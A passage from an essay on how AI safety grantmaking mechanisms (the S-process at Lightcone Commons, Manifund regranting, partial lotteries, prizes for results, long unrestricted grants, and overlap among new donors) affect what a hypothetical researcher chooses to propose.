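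This should weaken the pressure to suit a funder's average taste, because Ruth needs only one enthusiastic judge and loses nothing if the others think theory is hopeless. But she may be tempted to make the theorem sound more exciting than it is. The lone enthusiast is also sometimes wrong, and the fund then pays for a project that a vote would have stopped.

Lightcone Commons also uses the S-process, as Mowshowitz explained, but with simpler inputs. In the platform's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka asked evaluators to list projects in the order they would fund them. Donors can list projects, evaluators or both. When several people want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. A donor with $9 million and another with $1 million would pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards a $100,000 project. Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make.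 If only the smaller donor wanted to fund the project, that donor would pay the whole $100,000.

The platform also makes it harder to frame a project differently for each funder. Lightcone Commons complains on its website that people seeking grants often have to approach dozens of funders and work out how to frame a project for each. Its own evaluators all read the same document, so Ruth can't present her theorem as groundwork for tests to one and as decision theory to another. The same is true of its themed funds. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, an application to that fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enters the standard round, so an applicant who emphasizes the fund's theme has to show the same text to everyone else.

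Other features could make the evaluators think alike. By default, they can see one another's lists. Lightcone's staff also give each application between one and five stars and tag it by subject before the evaluators read it. A commenter asked whether this screening would steer money according to the staff's criteria. If six evaluators skip everything with two stars, Ruth has to please the screeners first. Habryka could hide the ratings and lists until each evaluator has made a first ranking.

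Evaluators also have a reason to please donors, because they earn 2 per cent of the money that donors direct through them. Habryka expected evaluators who took no part in discussions to attract less money, and he encouraged evaluators to explain their reasoning so that donors would trust them. An evaluator who suspects that donors dislike theory is in much the same position as Ruth. The fee is also reasonable payment for the work, which takes at least 40 to 50 hours to start with and 20 to 30 more each quarter.

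Donors who don't already trust an evaluator need about ten hours to choose one, or about 50 hours if they want to pick projects themselves. Applicants to the first round waited about two months after the deadline for an answer. When a commenter complained that this was slower than other major funders, Habryka replied that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions typically taking two to three weeks.

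### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets and lets each make grants alone. Manifund has worked this way since 2023, and four of its regrantors paid for Timaeus's first months, an example of how regranting can help fund an unusual idea. Ruth would need to convince only one person, perhaps someone who can read a proof. She could also get an answer quickly. *Find funding fast*, a Manifund post, contrasts funders that take months to decide with others that confirm in days. Even a fast refusal would help, because she could try someone else before her savings run out.

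The weakness of regranting is that any one regrantor can make a bad grant. If 20 regrantors decide independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly backing a particular harmful project, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will back it. Manifund publishes grants with the regrantor's reasons, so other people can object, and a donor can require a review before the money goes out. But if the reviewers all have the same taste, they will tend to reject unusual projects along with harmful ones.

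Regrantors may also start guessing what their own donors want. Lightcone Commons lets donors give people budgets for immediate grants. If a grantor pays a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allotted to the project in the next round refills the grantor's budget. Habryka encourages donors to enlarge the budgets of people whose grants turn out well and to refill part of the money for near misses. Refilling lets a grantor act early without paying twice for projects that the evaluators will support anyway. But a grantor who gives Ruth $10,000 when no evaluator likes theory has $10,000 less to give, and could back more projects over a year by predicting the evaluators' choices. A donor who wants independent bets would have to refill some budgets regardless of the round's results.

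No study appears to have compared how applicants approach regrantors and committees. Manifund's public proposals would be a good place to start, since some Manifund applicants have also applied to conventional funds.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, graders reject the weak applications, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots for the rest. Once Ruth's application is in the draw, appealing more to the graders doesn't raise her chance of funding. If her theorem and her tests would both qualify for the draw and a quarter of the entries win, she should propose the theorem, because its expected value is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and that of the tests is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5.

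But her proposal has to qualify for the draw first. If the tests have a 90 per cent chance of qualifying, she will prefer to propose the theorem only if she thinks it has more than a 54 per cent chance. A lottery with a strict entry requirement therefore just moves the tailoring to an earlier stage.

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019), Shahar Avin used a simulation to study how lotteries might affect a whole field. In his model, scientists explore a landscape where each location represents a research approach and its height represents how significant the results would be. A central funder chooses who explores. Funders imitating peer review could judge only approaches close to those already tried, so they kept choosing the best of the familiar ones. On large landscapes, funding that included random choice did significantly better than peer review because some of the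 money went to approaches that nobody could yet assess.

The result depends on how much of the landscape is still unknown, and Avin found that it didn't hold in every setting. It could plausibly hold in AI safety, since researchers disagree about which approaches have any chance of working. The simulation is an argument for random choice even when nobody tailors their work, but it can't show whether a lottery would change what people propose, because its scientists don't write proposals or worry about renewals.

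There is a little evidence on how lotteries affect applicants from New Zealand, where the Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. Panels check only that a proposal is workable and could be transformative. For *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 of 325 replied. Sixty-three per cent thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants, but only 40 per cent wanted it for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how much time they spent on their applications.

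That suggests a lottery doesn't save applicants work, but time isn't a good measure of tailoring, because someone could spend the same three weeks on a bolder idea. Past winners also liked the lottery more than losers did, so the survey responses may partly reflect whether people had won.

How much quality a fund loses by using a lottery depends on how good its graders are. Suppose the values of the qualifying projects are spread evenly between 6 and 10, and the fund can pay for a quarter of them. Perfect graders would pick projects worth 9.5 on average, while a lottery would pick projects worth 8 on average, a loss of about 16 per cent. If the graders can't tell these projects apart, the lottery doesn't reduce quality and saves them time. A hits-based funder would lose much more if its staff can spot the rare enormous success.

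A lottery would also make refusals more honest. If the fund told Ruth that her theorem had qualified but lost the draw, she would know that the fund was open to theory and would have no reason to switch.

### Judging results instead of proposals

*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom, 2021) compares judging proposals with judging finished work. In its model, a result is valuable when it changes what other scientists believe.

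Suppose Ruth is 80 per cent sure that an experiment would show her theorem applies to language models, but her colleagues give it only a 10 per cent chance. Their estimate would rise by 90 percentage points if she is right and fall by 10 if she is wrong. By her odds, the experiment should move their estimate by 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 points on average. Her other idea is a test whose two possible results everyone considers equally likely, so it would move their estimate by 50 points either way.

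| Who is judging | Theorem experiment | Coin-toss test |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, expecting colleagues to judge the result | 74 points | 50 points |
| A sceptical colleague, judging the proposal | 18 points | 50 points |

The colleague uses their own odds, so the figure for the theorem is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. Ruth does better by submitting the test if a fund judges proposals, but if it pays for results, she can bet on knowing something her colleagues don't. Gross and Bergstrom point out that most researchers face both pressures, because they need a grant before the work and a good reception after it.

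They also found that reviewers' preferences depend on which question they have in mind. Suppose a reviewer privately agrees with Ruth. If asked how much the experiment would change their own opinion, they would expect a shift of 32 points and prefer the coin-toss test. If asked how much it would change opinion in the field, they would say 74 and prefer the theorem. A funder could easily try changing the wording of the question.

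A prize paid only for results would be hard on Ruth, who has rent to pay while she works. If she has a 40 per cent chance of proving the theorem, the prize would have to be $250,000 to be worth $100,000 on average, and she would still probably get nothing. People with savings could take that risk more easily. She might also choose her theorem to suit whoever will judge the prize in three years, and she knows even less about that person than about today's grantmakers.

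A later paper by Gross and Bergstrom, *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024), describes another drawback. When a project fails, the funder often can't tell whether the researcher took a bold risk or did little work. Rewarding success makes people work harder, but it also pushes them towards safe projects that are sure to produce some evidence of effort. Prizes would suit Ruth best on top of a salary, for instance if a funder covered her living costs and kept a separate sum for surprising results.

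### Long, unrestricted support

Funders can also back a person for several years and let them choose the work. The best-known evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American foundation. During the period studied, it appointed biomedical scientists for renewable five-year terms, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and goals fixed in advance. After their appointments, the HHMI investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the NIH-funded scientists and moved into newer lines of research. They also wrote more papers that drew few citations, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

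HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and it may have picked people who were about to do their best work anyway. Its funding was both generous and flexible, so the study can't isolate the effect of flexibility. These scientists had also already succeeded under the ordinary system. Ruth would first need a record good enough for such an appointment, and she might build it by working on evaluations.

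The main drawback of long grants is that fewer people get a chance. With $1 million, a fund could pay ten researchers $100,000 each for one year or two of them for five years. With the five-year grants, it would also take longer to find out if it had chosen badly. A researcher in the fourth year of five still has to think about renewal, though HHMI eased this by phasing out support for people it didn't renew.

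### New donors and familiar advisers

Most of these procedures work better when the people judging applications have different tastes. The funders who arrived in 2026 have added money, but it is less clear whether their tastes differ from those of existing funders.

Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first Lightcone Commons round totaled about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Both were already major donors to AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, both run by Caleb Parikh, offered about $2 million each. Of the large sums, only the $5 million or more from two anonymous donors may have come from new funders.

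The evaluators are more varied than the funders. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come from MIRI, which did agent foundations research for years, and would probably rank projects very differently from Coefficient Giving's staff. Another evaluator, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, had felt pressure to exaggerate in her own applications. Lightcone Commons has therefore given budgets to some people with minority preferences. But other evaluators have worked in grantmaking before. Mowshowitz has judged for SFF, Habryka used to work with the Long-Term Future Fund, and Parikh ran it.

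There is also some overlap with the other new sources of money. Habryka named Leech among the people he hoped to recruit, and Leech already reviews for the grantmaking.ai round. Another reviewer is Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, where many newcomers train. Manifund distributes the round's grants, and its founder, Austin Chen, advises the organisers. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic, two of the larger funders, are also collaborating. Astralis announced this in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its call worth about $10 million for work on countries other than the United States and China. Applicants working on this subject therefore don't have two independent chances of funding from them.

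Overlap is hard to avoid when so few people do this job. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expected the field's few dozen grantmakers to soon direct more than $1 billion a year. New donors who want experienced advice will mostly have to get it from them. Coefficient has called for more independent donors, and estimates that the opportunities it recommends to others are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Independent donors could fund work that Good Ventures avoids, but those who choose from Coefficient's recommendations still rely on its staff's judgment.

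Public databases could help donors form their own opinions or copy each other. Manifund's Trace lets anyone browse grants by funder and recipient, so Ruth can look for someone who has funded theory before. The organisers of the grantmaking.ai round promised to publish applications, reviews and decisions, which would let her compare success rates by topic. She can't do that with ordinary grant lists, which leave out rejected applications. But the organisers also want a new donor with $500,000 to quickly find 15 projects that several trusted people already recommend. A donor who uses the site this way follows those people's opinions instead of forming their own. Public reviews may also be blander than private ones, since reviewers will have to face the people they criticise.

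Lightcone Commons could measure how independent its evaluators are by recording each evaluator's rankings before they see anyone else's. If two evaluators already agree on most of their top 20 projects, applicants should treat them as little more than one judge. If they agree only after discussion, the platform is making their tastes more alike, though good arguments could be the reason.

The new money may also disappear all at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on his draft thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude had put it at 10 per cent. Chen suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz, AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation all have much of their wealth tied to AI. In a crash, the funders' different tastes would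 give Ruth little protection. If she had chosen her theorem because nine funders were willing to consider it, and only two of them could still pay, the tests would again be the better choice.
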